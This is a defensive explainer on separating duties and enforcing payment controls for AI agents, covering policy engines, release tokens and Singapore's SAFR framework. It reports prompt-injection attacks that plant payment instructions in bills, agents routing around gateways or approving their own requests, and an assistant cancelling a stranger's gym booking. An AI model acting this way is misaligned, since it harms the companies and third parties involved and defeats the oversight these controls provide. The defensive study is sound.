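A company can create an "invoice preparer" agent and a "payment checker" agent in a few minutes. To test whether this actually separates their duties, it can assume that an attacker fully controls the preparer and work out whether the attacker could move money without also defeating another agent or person.

If two agents share the same bank credentials, an attacker who takes control of one also gains the other's access to the bank. Tang and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, limited to one user, one set of permissions and one session. They note that an identity does not limit what an agent does within its permissions, and that cancelling a credential does not stop requests already under way.

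A company's existing checks can also miss separate logins. *Access Control and Segregation of Duties* warns about service principals, the accounts that software uses to log in to Microsoft's systems. They don't belong to user groups, so a rule that blocks a combination of roles by checking group membership may not apply to them. The guide recommends auditing their permissions separately every quarter.

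Agents may share an orchestrator, the program that starts them, passes messages between them and often holds their credentials. A faulty or hijacked orchestrator could attach the checker's acceptance to a different payment or forge an acceptance. To prevent this, the checker can sign its verdict and the exact proposal together with a key the orchestrator cannot use, and the payment software can verify the signature.

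Delegation can also let an agent in effect approve its own payment. The preparer might ask a second agent for approval, and the second might pass the request to a third that the preparer started. The log would still show three agents. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* quotes an industry analysis that describes how agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by "routing through each other." The paper's experiment leaves out collusion between agents. A company could record who started each agent and who delegated to it, and reject any checker whose chain leads back to the preparer or to the same responsible employee.

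Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise companies to distinguish what an agent's system access lets it do from what it has authority to do. If an agent is instructed not to approve its own payments but its login lets it do so, the company still needs to change the login.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

Agents with separate credentials can still fail together. They may read the same forged invoice, or run on models that misread it in the same way. The chance that two checkers both miss a bad payment is the first checker's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the second also misses. Here is the arithmetic for 10,000 bad proposals, with invented rates:

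| | Independent checkers | Checkers with shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| First checker misses | 5%, or 500 | 5%, or 500 |
| Second checker misses, out of those 500 | 5%, or 25 | 60%, or 300 |
| Both miss | 0.25% | 3% |

Suppose two checkers each review the same 10,000 bad proposals, and the first misses 500. If the second misses 300 of those 500 and 200 of the other 9,500, both have a 5% miss rate. Together they let through 300 bad payments, twelve times the 25 expected if their mistakes were independent. Testing each checker separately would not reveal the shared mistakes, because it would show only that each misses 5%.

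The 60% figure is realistic for some tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known labels. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always err together. If two models each err 8% of the time, this correlation implies that when one errs, the other errs in about 60% of cases:

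0.08 + 0.56 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.595

Different language models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions and a résumé-screening task. In one collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared a larger proportion of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

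Choosing a different provider may help, but the evidence conflicts. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labelling for online shops, found a correlation of 0.34 across model families and 0.53 within a family.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewing, which is closer to a checker's job, on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. In one set of runs, a fresh session of Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. GPT-5.4 missed 65 (69%) of the 94 errors that Claude missed, compared with 57% of all the errors. Together, the mixed pair found 85 errors, while two Claude sessions found 64. But two GPT-5.4 sessions did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain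 may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. An automated program matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

Adding more models has a limited effect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using 1,000 examples that 100 people had each labelled. All nine were wrong on 51 examples, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth from the number of judges, n, and their average error correlation, r:

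effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A panel of nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 between them was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

These voting results don't carry over directly to payments, because a company can require every checker to accept. An extra checker then cannot release a payment that the others refused, although it may block good ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models this arrangement mathematically. The wrong payments that pass the first checker are disproportionately the ones that fool similar checkers, so each further check catches less. In Han's example, half of the items are wrong, each checker catches 70% of errors on average, and the correlation between checkers is 0.3. After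 five checks, 4.7% of the items that pass are still wrong, compared with 0.24% if the checkers were independent. If no checker in a group of similar ones can recognize a kind of error, adding more of them never removes it.

Some designs assume that errors in separate runs are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) justifies this assumption by giving each run a different random seed and temperature. This varies the output, but every run may still have the same gap in its training or read the same false document.

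Calling in a person only when the agents disagree is also risky. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, modelled nine agents that all receive flawed evidence in 10% of cases. When that evidence made each agent wrong 90% of the time, checking the close votes left 9.98% of decisions wrong, while checking the same number at random left 9.41%. Agents misled by the same evidence usually agree, so their votes are rarely close. When the flawed evidence made each agent wrong 80% of the time, checking the close votes worked better, leaving 7.93% of decisions wrong compared with 9.06% for random checks.

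None of these studies measured payment checking, so a company cannot use them to estimate its own miss rate. It can measure that rate by running both checkers on proposals known to be bad and counting how many pass both. Han argues that such a test should use the preparing agent's own past errors, because a checker may do well on invented errors but badly on the ones that agent tends to make.

### Human, agent or fixed software as the checker

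When an agent prepares a payment, the company can have a person, another agent or deterministic software check it. Deterministic software applies fixed rules and gives the same answer to the same input.

| Checker | Main advantage | Main weakness | If a forged change of account precedes the $48,200 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Can phone the supplier and use knowledge that is not in the documents | May approve without looking closely | Catches it by calling a known number, but probably not by reading the screen |
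| Agent | Can read unfamiliar documents at any hour | May accept the same false evidence as the preparer | May notice the suspicious request or believe it |
| Deterministic software | Does not interpret persuasive text | Checks only what its rules cover and depends on the data it uses | Stops 9023 if the supplier file still contains 4417, and passes it if somebody has changed the file |

Human checkers are most useful when they have information the agent lacks. Tang and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a file built from the original records, because people who read only the agent's account tend to accept it. Providing the file does not ensure that reviewers examine it closely. Some indirect evidence suggests that people's mistakes overlap less than models' do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models on 568 forecasting questions,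 and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This does not show that a finance manager's mistakes are independent of the agent's.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* says that Microsoft's example for financial services also has one agent prepare transactions and another validate them. A company that does this should let the checker fetch the order and supplier record itself, because a summary from the preparer would repeat the preparer's mistakes. Using a different model for the checker may also help. NIST sets a stricter standard for a similar case, filters that inspect data passing between secure systems. It counts two filters as independent only if they use different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes.

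Deterministic software is best for exact comparisons, such as whether the account, amount and currency match. But as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, such checks do not prevent failures caused by incorrect data, defective code or a weak policy.

It would be misleading to treat the three as substitutes, since each misses different things.

In a sensible arrangement, payment software runs the deterministic checks on every payment, a person reviews payments to new or changed payees, and a second agent can hold a payment but never release one. None of the studies above tests this combination on real payments.

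### Firms with too few staff

A firm with only an owner and one bookkeeper cannot assign each of the eight duties to a different person. It should first make sure that nobody except the owner can both change a supplier's account and release a payment. The agent can prepare payments, the bookkeeper can check invoices and phone suppliers about account changes, and the owner can approve payments and confirm new accounts in the bank's portal. If the bookkeeper also manages the agent's login and instructions, the agent doesn't count as a separate party, because the bookkeeper can make it propose anything.

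The owner now holds two duties that a larger firm would separate. Accountants call the measures that make up for such a gap compensating controls. A small firm can use several:

- The owner gets statements and new-payee alerts directly from the bank, so the bookkeeper cannot alter them first.
- An outside accountant reconciles the account every month and reviews all changes to the supplier file.
- The bank enforces a daily limit that neither the agent nor the bookkeeper can raise.
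- The agent's payments come from a separate account that holds only enough for the week's bills, with no overdraft.

The bank limit and the separate account restrict a theft before the money leaves, while the statement reviews find it only afterward. If the separate account holds $6,000, a thief who controls the agent cannot take $48,200 from it, but the owner will have to move money in by hand when a large invoice arrives.

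## Permission checks at the moment of action

A permission check just before release at 10:20 lets the company notice if the supplier's account has changed since the finance manager approved the $48,200 payment. A policy engine usually runs this check. It is deterministic software outside the model that tests a payment proposal against written rules. Davidovic and Tourpe's note for the IMF puts such checks in a separate layer, between the one where an agent plans and the one where money settles.

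### One check from start to finish

The engine first authenticates the agent. Anyone can type a name into a message, so the agent signs its request with a secret key or presents a credential that the company issued to it alone. The IETF's *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an early draft, not an agreed standard, warns of cases where a company approves one bot but another makes the payment. A bank dealing with another company's agent also needs to know whom the agent represents. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a worldwide system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can assign liability for such payments, but that firms lack practical ways to show that they have delegated authority to an agent.

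Next, the engine loads the agent's mandate from a register that the agent cannot edit. If the engine accepted the agent's own copy, a hijacked agent could supply one with broader permissions. In the example, the mandate lets the agent pay suppliers that have an open purchase order, from one named account, by batch transfer or wire, up to $50,000 per payment, until 31 December.

The engine then validates the proposal, which must arrive as fixed fields rather than free text. It rejects any proposal with missing fields or an ambiguous amount. For example, "48.200" means 48,200 in Germany but 48.2 in the United States. The invoice can be attached for a person to read, but the engine takes no instructions from it.

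After that, the engine fetches current facts from the supplier file, the purchase order, the payment history, the bank balance and the sanctions lists, rather than relying on the agent for any of them. The engine in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) likewise takes facts from tool results and the user's messages, but never from the model's own claims. The engine should fetch these facts late because, as the IETF draft explains, an account may be added to a risk list after approval while the earlier checks still show as passed.

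Finally, the engine applies the rules and returns an outcome with a reason code, a short fixed label that other software can act on. The approved proposal names account 4417, but the supplier file now lists 9023, so the rules do not allow automatic release. The engine escalates the proposal to a person with the code ACCOUNT_MISMATCH.

Reason codes help the agent's software respond correctly. For example, it can retry after FACT_UNAVAILABLE but not after DUPLICATE. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* returns each denial as a protocol error so that the agent's software cannot mistake it for a successful result. The agent should receive less detail than staff, because a hijacked agent that learns the exact threshold can propose a payment just below it.

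A permission check needs to cover both the sender's identity and the details of the payment. *aiAuthZ* compares three designs on nine documented agent incidents. The design that checked both the sender and the details blocked all nine, one that checked only the details blocked four, and one based on delegation tokens blocked none. The author built the design that blocked all nine, and the other two were modelled on published systems.

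### A short rule set

These rules would suit a mid-sized company. The amounts are invented.

```
DENY if the agent's credential is invalid             AGENT_UNVERIFIED
DENY if the mandate is not in force                   NO_MANDATE
DENY if the mandate does not cover the payer account,
     amount, purpose or route                         OUTSIDE_MANDATE
DENY if a field is missing or ambiguous               BAD_PROPOSAL
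DENY if a required fact is missing or too old         FACT_UNAVAILABLE
DENY if the payee resembles a sanctioned party        SANCTIONS_HOLD
DENY if this invoice is already paid or in progress   DUPLICATE

ESCALATE if the account differs from the supplier file

ACCOUNT_MISMATCH
ESCALATE if nobody has confirmed the account by phone

ACCOUNT_UNCONFIRMED

If no valid approval covers this exact proposal:
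  ESCALATE if amount >= $10,000                       AMOUNT
  ESCALATE if 7-day total to payee + amount > $25,000 PAYEE_TOTAL
  ESCALATE if payee and amount match a recent payment
           and the invoice numbers are similar        POSSIBLE_DUPLICATE
  ESCALATE if the route is a wire or instant payment  FAST_ROUTE
  ESCALATE if it is outside business hours            UNUSUAL_TIME

In one indivisible step:
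  DENY if 24-hour total + reserved + amount > $100,000

DAILY_CAP
  otherwise reserve the amount and ALLOW              WITHIN_RULES
```

The engine works through the blocks from top to bottom, and a denial ends the check. If several escalations apply, the engine returns all of them so that the reviewer sees every reason. It reaches the last block only if no escalation applies. After a person resolves an escalation, the engine runs the whole check again, because other facts may have changed while the payment waited.

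The engine should take the purpose of a payment from the purchase order rather than from the agent's label, because an agent could describe any payment as "office supplies".

Duplicates need two rules because the same invoice can be entered under slightly different numbers. A supplier may email INV-1042, and a clerk may later scan the same bill as INV1042. The engine can safely refuse an exact repeat, but a person needs to review a similar one. Matching on payee and amount alone would block legitimate recurring payments, such as monthly rent.

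Sanctions screening also relies on approximate matching, since the same name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Many matches are therefore false alarms, which a compliance officer has to clear. The finance manager should not be able to bypass this review. A name search also misses some prohibited payees. American rules, for example, generally block companies that are at least half owned by sanctioned parties, even if the companies themselves are not on the list.

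### Limits that hold across several payments

A limit on single payments is easy to get around. If a company reviews only payments of $10,000 or more, an agent can send one payee $57,000 without review by making six payments of $9,500. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that checks on individual actions have this weakness, because several permitted calls can still add up to an outcome nobody wanted.

The PAYEE_TOTAL rule stops the third payment. The first two come to $19,000, and the third would bring the total to $28,500, above the $25,000 limit. The engine should keep totals by destination account as well as by supplier name, because a thief may register one account under several names. A total for each agent helps catch a thief who spreads payments across many accounts. A thief who sends $9,500 every eight days still avoids the seven-day rule, so the company also needs a monthly total.

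For ordinary purchases, the purchase order is a better limit. Six payments of $9,500 are normal instalments on a $57,000 order, but on a $9,500 order the second payment would exceed the amount ordered.

Timing creates a different problem when, for example, a company has a daily cap of $100,000 and two agents each propose a $60,000 payment at the same moment.

| Step | Without reservations | With reservations |
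|---|---|---|
| Engine tests payment A | Total is $0, so A passes | Total is $0, so A passes and the engine reserves $60,000 |
| Engine tests payment B before the bank has confirmed A | Total is still $0, so B passes | $60,000 is reserved and B would make $120,000, so the engine refuses it |
| Money sent | $120,000 | $60,000 |

Each answer in the middle column is correct when the engine returns it, but together they allow payments that exceed the cap. To prevent this, the engine has to check the cap and reserve the amount in one indivisible step, so that no other payment can be approved in between. If the company runs several copies of the engine, they must all use the same running total.

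AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes a commercial service that deducts the amount from the budget before signing the payment and restores it if signing fails. For a bank payment, the engine can free the reservation if the bank rejects the instruction. If the bank does not reply, the engine should keep the reservation until someone finds out what happened.

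The cap should cover the past 24 hours instead of resetting at midnight. Otherwise an agent could send $100,000 at 23:55 and another $100,000 ten minutes later.

### Why the check runs outside the model

A sentence in a supplier's invoice can influence whether an agent follows the payment rules a company has written into the model's instructions, because the model processes the instructions and the invoice as text in the same context.

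AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, provides the standard test of this weakness. An agent with access to a simulated bank account receives an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, but the bill contains planted instructions to pay an attacker. The original results are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested, and some of the tasks had faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one task in which the bill file lacked the details the agent needed to pay it.

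Yu and colleagues ran the banking tasks on a newer model, gemma-4-26B, which is relatively small and which anyone can download. With no defence, 46.5% of attacks on it succeeded. That figure doesn't apply to the strongest models. *aiAuthZ* tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, most of them unrelated to payments. Among the models it tested fully, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. The most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. A company that relies on refusals would have to retest them each time it changed models.

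Filters that remove suspicious text can look better in tests than they are. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of one fixed attack on the banking tasks to zero. The attack put its instruction in a conspicuous block, which the filter removed. Because a thief can reword an invoice as many times as necessary, *AutoDojo* also generates adaptive attacks with different wording.

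Cryptographic signatures don't prevent an agent from being manipulated. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) attacked a shopping agent that used signed purchase mandates. Planted text manipulated the agent's product rankings in every attempt, without breaking a signature.

Agents can also take unauthorized actions without an attacker. SC Media's commentary *The API was built for applications* cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 122 runs. It also describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found that the gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the place of the person ahead of him. The gym's server should have refused the cancellation. Similarly, a payment limit that exists only on the approval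 screen won't stop an agent that sends instructions straight to the server.

When the policy engine runs outside the model, injected text may still lead the agent to propose a bad payment, but it cannot change the rules that the proposal has to pass. This holds only if the agent cannot access the engine's settings, so *aiAuthZ* runs its gateway on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. It also denies any tool not listed in its policy.

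*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests an engine by simulating an attacker who has taken over the model completely. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test inserts the attacker's call directly. This is a good way for a bank to test its own engine, because the result still holds if a later model is easier to fool.

### What policy engines stop in tests

*AgentSpec* (2025) provides a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent starts a transaction and the amount exceeds a threshold, the software asks the user to confirm. The idea fits payments well, but the tests covered agents that run code, control robots or drive vehicles.

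*Progent* (2025) has more evidence from banking tasks. Its rules specify which tools an agent may call and what values it may pass to them. Some rules are general, such as one that always allows harmless lookups. A language model writes the others for each task from the user's request.

Yu and colleagues compared that version of Progent with NOMOS, whose rules come from the written policy and stay the same for every task. They ran both on the same banking tasks with the same model, using 288 task-attack pairs.

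| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, rules written for each task | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, rules from the written policy | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Progent let 16 attacks through. In nine of them, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month". The request did not name an account, so the rules the model derived from it could not restrict the account, and the attacker's account number passed. NOMOS blocked these because its policy allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history.

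The comparison doesn't show that Progent is a weak engine, because Yu and colleagues, who built NOMOS, could test only the version with automatically written rules. They report that in Progent's own tests, hand-written rules cut the attack success rate across AgentDojo from 39.9% to zero. *Bounded Agents* compared its engine with Progent using hand-written rules. Progent did better by an average of 1.6 percentage points, a difference small enough to count as equivalent under the study's preset criterion. Where the rules come from seems to matter more than which engine applies them.

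In 8 of the 288 combinations with NOMOS, the agent redirected the attacker's payment to someone already in the transaction history. The benchmark still recorded zero successful attacks because the attacker's account received nothing, but a company would have sent money to the wrong party.

An attacker can also manipulate the amount of a payment. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A planted "correction" inflates the total, so the agent uses the right tool and pays the right colleague but sends too much. Checking the amount against the original card transaction would reveal the error, which a rule about payees would not detect.

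### Mistakes in the rules themselves

Someone has to translate the company's written policy into rules, and a deterministic engine applies those rules even if they are badly written. Yu and colleagues had a language model translate customer-service policies for an airline and a retailer. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer. In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookups needed to authenticate the user.

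Some faults in rules appear only in use. When Yu and colleagues replayed rules against recordings of earlier work, one development rule refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in runs that had completed their task. A company can do the same with last quarter's payments by running new rules without blocking anything and checking which good payments they would have stopped.

The company should also test the rules on attacks designed for finance. *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark, includes impersonation of authority and emotional pressure as well as injected commands. Its first attacks came from compliance professionals and security researchers. A test for the invoice agent might include a message from someone posing as the chief executive, saying a shipment will be lost unless the money leaves within ten minutes.

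### Singapore's SAFR framework

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with banks and technology firms. SAFR is a framework for checking agents' actions before they take effect, and it covers payments, trading orders, credit applications, regulatory reports and insurance claims. *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes four components.

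| Component | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Matches each proposed action to a registered agent before any other check | Confirms that the invoice agent sent the proposal |
| Controls repository | Holds rules drawn from company policy, regulation, product terms and users' mandates | Contains the rule about the supplier's account |
| Disposition engine | Tests the action against the rules and chooses an outcome | Finds that 4417 does not match 9023 |
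| Audit log | Keeps an append-only record of every decision | Stores the proposal, the rule and the outcome |

The components work on a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, its reasons and its evidence.

The disposition engine has four possible outcomes. "Deny" stops the action, "escalate" sends it to a person, and "auto-execute" lets it proceed. "Observe" also lets it proceed but flags it for monitoring. This is too late to stop an instant payment, so "observe" makes more sense for a batch transfer that the company can still withdraw. The engine should escalate the $48,200 payment.

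Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, a software vendor's blog post, lists the factors that SAFR uses to set these outcomes: whether the action is reversible, how much money it involves, its effect on customers, its regulatory sensitivity, and how unusual it is. Boksic adds that some of SAFR's controls are deterministic, such as exposure limits, while others are often probabilistic, such as a judgment of the quality of the agent's evidence. In payments, it would be prudent to let probabilistic controls only add caution, so that a poor score could turn an automatic payment into an escalation but a good score could never cancel a denial.

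An institution can connect its agents to SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. In native integration, the agent produces a governance record before each proposed action. In the gateway model, separate software intercepts the calls that existing agents make to other systems.

Native integration can capture the agent's reasons, which a gateway may not see. But the institution has to make sure that an agent cannot pay without submitting a record, so the payment adapter should refuse any payment that lacks one. An agent's own record may also be false. According to Boksic, the SAFR paper acknowledges that a sophisticated injection could produce an invented but consistent account of what the agent did.

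A gateway is easier to add to agents from outside vendors, but it can check only the calls that pass through it. In the tests for *aiAuthZ*, two agent programs kept their own built-in tools alongside the gateway. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

Fintech News Singapore lists SAFR case studies from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, OCBC with Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, agents in the payment and treasury cases execute routine transactions within predefined mandates. Neither summary gives transaction values, error rates or a comparison with a system without SAFR. The cases are evidence that firms have applied SAFR, but not that it has prevented losses.

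SAFR is an industry reference model, not regulatory guidance, and according to Baker McKenzie (2026) it neither sets supervisory expectations nor anticipates future ones. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because MAS's earlier voluntary frameworks later shaped its supervision. Vendors have already begun to use the name. Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance* claims that the company's platform satisfies all of SAFR's components.

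### When a service or data source is down

When a check cannot finish, it either blocks the payment (fails closed) or lets it through (fails open). Software can fail open by accident, for example when a program queries the sanctions service about a payee, gets no reply within two seconds and treats the missing reply as "no match". The program needs separate results for "no match" and "no answer".

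Some facts can come from a recent copy. Others have to be current.

| Unavailable source | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Sanctions service | Screen against a local copy if it is the latest published list, otherwise hold the payment |
| Supplier file | Hold the payment. A copy from 10:04 would still show 4417 and miss the change at 10:05 |
| Running totals | Hold the payment, because nobody knows how much of the daily cap remains |
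| Policy engine | Switch to a standby with the same rules and the same totals, or hold every payment |

A held payment stays in a queue. When the service is available again, the engine should rerun the whole check, not just the missing part.

Failing closed can be costly. Employees may get their wages late, or the company may miss a loan payment. A company therefore needs a manual route for payments that cannot wait. It must be at least as strict as the automatic route, because otherwise a thief could disable the rule service to push a payment onto the easier path. A safe manual route needs the following:

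- Two authorized people, neither of whom entered the payment, open the route for that payment only. The agent has no access to it.
- They confirm the account by phoning a known number and screen the payee against the official sanctions list.
- They write down why the payment cannot wait and which checks they could not complete.
- The bank enforces a separate cap on the route.
- They cancel the queued copy before sending the payment, so that the engine does not pay it again when the service returns.
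- Their access expires the same day, and a colleague reviews the payment afterward.

The company also has to add manual payments to the running totals before it restarts automatic release. If staff sent $70,000 by hand and the engine still shows $0, the agents could send another $100,000 that day.

### Legitimate but unusual payments

Written rules cannot allow for every legitimate payment. Suppose a pipe bursts in the company's warehouse on a Sunday. The only available plumber wants $12,000 by instant payment before starting work. There is no purchase order, and the plumber is not in the supplier file. The rule set above denies the payment because the agent's mandate covers neither the purpose nor the route.

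Both engines with strong results on the banking tasks blocked legitimate payments of this kind. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked one genuine first payment to a new recipient. NOMOS blocked payment of a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. In the runs without attacks, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks with NOMOS and 79.2% with no defence, a difference that could be due to chance because there were only 16 tasks.

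In these benchmarks, a refused payment usually meant a failed task. In a company, the denial applies only to the agent. The finance manager can still call the plumber, check the business and pay from the bank's own portal, where the bank's limits and screening apply. The unusual payment takes longer but remains possible. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep a way to pay without the agent, but a weak reason to let the agent set the rules aside.

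If unusual payments are common, staff who handle dozens of exceptions a day will be tempted to loosen the rules or approve payments without looking. If burst pipes keep causing these exceptions, the company can vet two emergency plumbers in advance and allow payments of up to $15,000 to either of them.

Rules can also miss a harmful payment that looks ordinary. The NOMOS payments to known recipients and the inflated dinner bill would both pass a rule that checks only whether the payee is familiar. A company that tests its rules on old payments should therefore examine a sample of the payments the rules allow, as well as the ones they stop.

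## The release gate: one-time authority for one exact payment

After the policy engine allows a payment, the payment adapter still has to instruct the bank, and the payment can change before then. A release gate guards against this with a release token, a signed, short-lived credential that works once and only for one exact payment. The adapter sends nothing without a valid token, and the agent never holds the adapter's bank credentials.

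### From a proposal to a token

The same payment can be written in many ways, so software first puts its fields into a standard form. Otherwise, a hash function would turn 150, 150.0 and 150.00 into three unrelated fingerprints, even though they are the same amount. *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026), the early IETF draft on payment execution finality from the previous section, recommends a fixed number of decimals for each currency, such as two for euros and none for yen. The draft is one inventor's proposal and reports no tests, and Das has applied for a patent on related ideas.

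The standard form of the example payment might look like this, with full account numbers in practice:

```
payer account    3308
payee account    4417
amount           48200.00
currency         USD
purpose          invoice 20931
route            wire
```

The software hashes these lines. Suppose the result is b7e2 (the hashes in this example are again invented and shortened). The finance manager's approval at 10:02 applies to that hash, so the approval screen must show the same fields that the software hashed.

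If the hash leaves out a field, anyone can change that field and the hash will still match. Das lets a company leave out the free-text message to the payee if the company discloses this, but never the payee's account. When a company treats a currency conversion and the payment that follows as one payment, Das's hash covers both amounts, both currencies, the exchange rate or its source, and the payee's country.

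The policy engine then runs its checks. If it allows the payment, a token issuer outside the agent's control signs a token:

| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Payment hash | b7e2 | Sending a different payment |
| Adapter | Wire adapter 1 | Using the token at another bank or provider |
| Expiry | 10:30 | Sending the payment late |
| One-time number | 70915 | Using the token twice |
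| Approval reference | Entry 42 | Getting two tokens for one approval |
| Revocation counter | 4 | Using the token after someone cancels a mandate |

Engineers call the one-time number a nonce. The issuer signs with a private key, and the adapter verifies the signature with a matching public key that cannot produce new signatures.

A stolen release token is much less useful to a thief than a stolen password, because it can trigger only the payment that the company has already approved, once, to the same account. Das notes that an ordinary access token for a bank's payment service works for every instruction its holder can write.

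### What the adapter does

When the adapter receives an instruction and a token, it goes through these steps:

1. It verifies the issuer's signature and confirms that the token is for this adapter.
2. It rebuilds the standard form from the instruction it is about to send, hashes it, and compares the result with the hash in the token.
3. In one indivisible database step, it checks the expiry time, the revocation counter and the one-time number, and marks the number as used.
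4. It sends the instruction to the bank and stores the reply.

The second step provides no protection if the adapter accepts a hash that the agent supplies. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) requires the adapter to compute the hash from the outgoing request and to keep that request unchanged afterwards. Wang's tests, which used file uploads, exposed a fault in the third step. The software read the clock before waiting for its turn at the database, so a token could expire during the wait and still pass. Wang fixed this by reading the clock after the wait.

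*Provable Authority* (2026), which describes a protocol called ChainIT, works through a similar sequence for a routine $3,800 invoice. The agent writes the proposal, a ledger reserves $3,800, and a gateway issues a one-time credential. The adapter recomputes the hash, uses up the credential and submits the payment. When the same agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor, two people must approve, and their approval doesn't raise the agent's limits for the next payment. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a test.

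### The execution condition

Gong and colleagues call their design Authority-Inference Separation, because a model's conclusion that a payment should happen gives it no power to make the payment. They state the adapter's test as one condition:

Execute(I, t) = 1 ⟺ Verify(τ) = 1 ∧ Bind(τ, h(I)) = 1 ∧ t < t_exp ∧ Unused(n_τ) = 1

Here I is the payment instruction, t is the current time, τ (tau) is the token, h(I) is the hash of the instruction, t_exp is the token's expiry time and n_τ is its one-time number. The symbol ∧ means "and". In words, the adapter sends the payment if, and only if, the token is authentic, it belongs to this exact payment, it has not expired, and nobody has used it before. A second rule applies whenever the adapter accepts a payment:

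Execute(I, t) = 1 ⇒ Used(n_τ) ← 1

This marks the number as used in the same step as the decision to send.

The condition does not include approvals or spending limits, because the control software checks those before it issues τ. It also does not check whether someone cancelled the mandate after the issuer signed the token. A company has to add that check, which is why the token above includes a revocation counter.

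### The $48,200 payment reaches the gate

Suppose the company runs its policy check soon after the approval and gives the token a long life.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | The manager approves the payment to 4417, with hash b7e2 |
| 10:03 | The policy check passes, and the issuer signs a token for b7e2, valid until 10:30 |
| 10:05 | The account in the supplier file changes to 9023 |
| 10:20 | The finance system builds the wire instruction and takes the account number from the supplier file |

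The adapter hashes the instruction containing 9023 and gets 1d5c. The token is for b7e2, so the adapter refuses and sends nothing.

The issuer cannot solve this by signing a token for 1d5c, because no approval covers that hash. After an employee confirms the new account by phone, a payment to 9023 still needs a new proposal, approval, policy check and token.

The hash would not have caught the change to the supplier file if the finance system had instead copied 4417 from the approved proposal. The hash would have matched, and the adapter would have paid the old account. Only a policy check after 10:05 could have caught the change. The issuer should therefore wait for a fresh policy check just before release, then issue a token that expires quickly. In Das's example of an instant payment, the token lasts ten seconds.

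### Dynamic linking in European law

European law already ties some approvals to exact payments. The EU's technical standards on payment authentication, Delegated Regulation 2018/389, have applied since September 2019. When a customer approves an online payment under these rules, the bank must show them the amount and the payee. The approval generates a code specific to both, and changing either one invalidates the code. The regulation calls this dynamic linking.

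A release token applies the same idea to more of the payment, including the route, purpose and time. It can also help companies that dynamic linking doesn't cover. EU rules let banks skip this kind of authentication for companies that pay through dedicated corporate systems, if the national regulator is satisfied with their security. A finance department with a direct connection to its bank therefore can't assume that the law requires each approval to be tied to an amount and a payee.

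### When the bank does not answer

If the connection drops after the adapter sends the $48,200 instruction, a retry may pay the supplier twice (discussed in the section on approval records), because the bank may already have paid or the instruction may still be waiting in its systems. A retry is safe only if the instruction never arrived.

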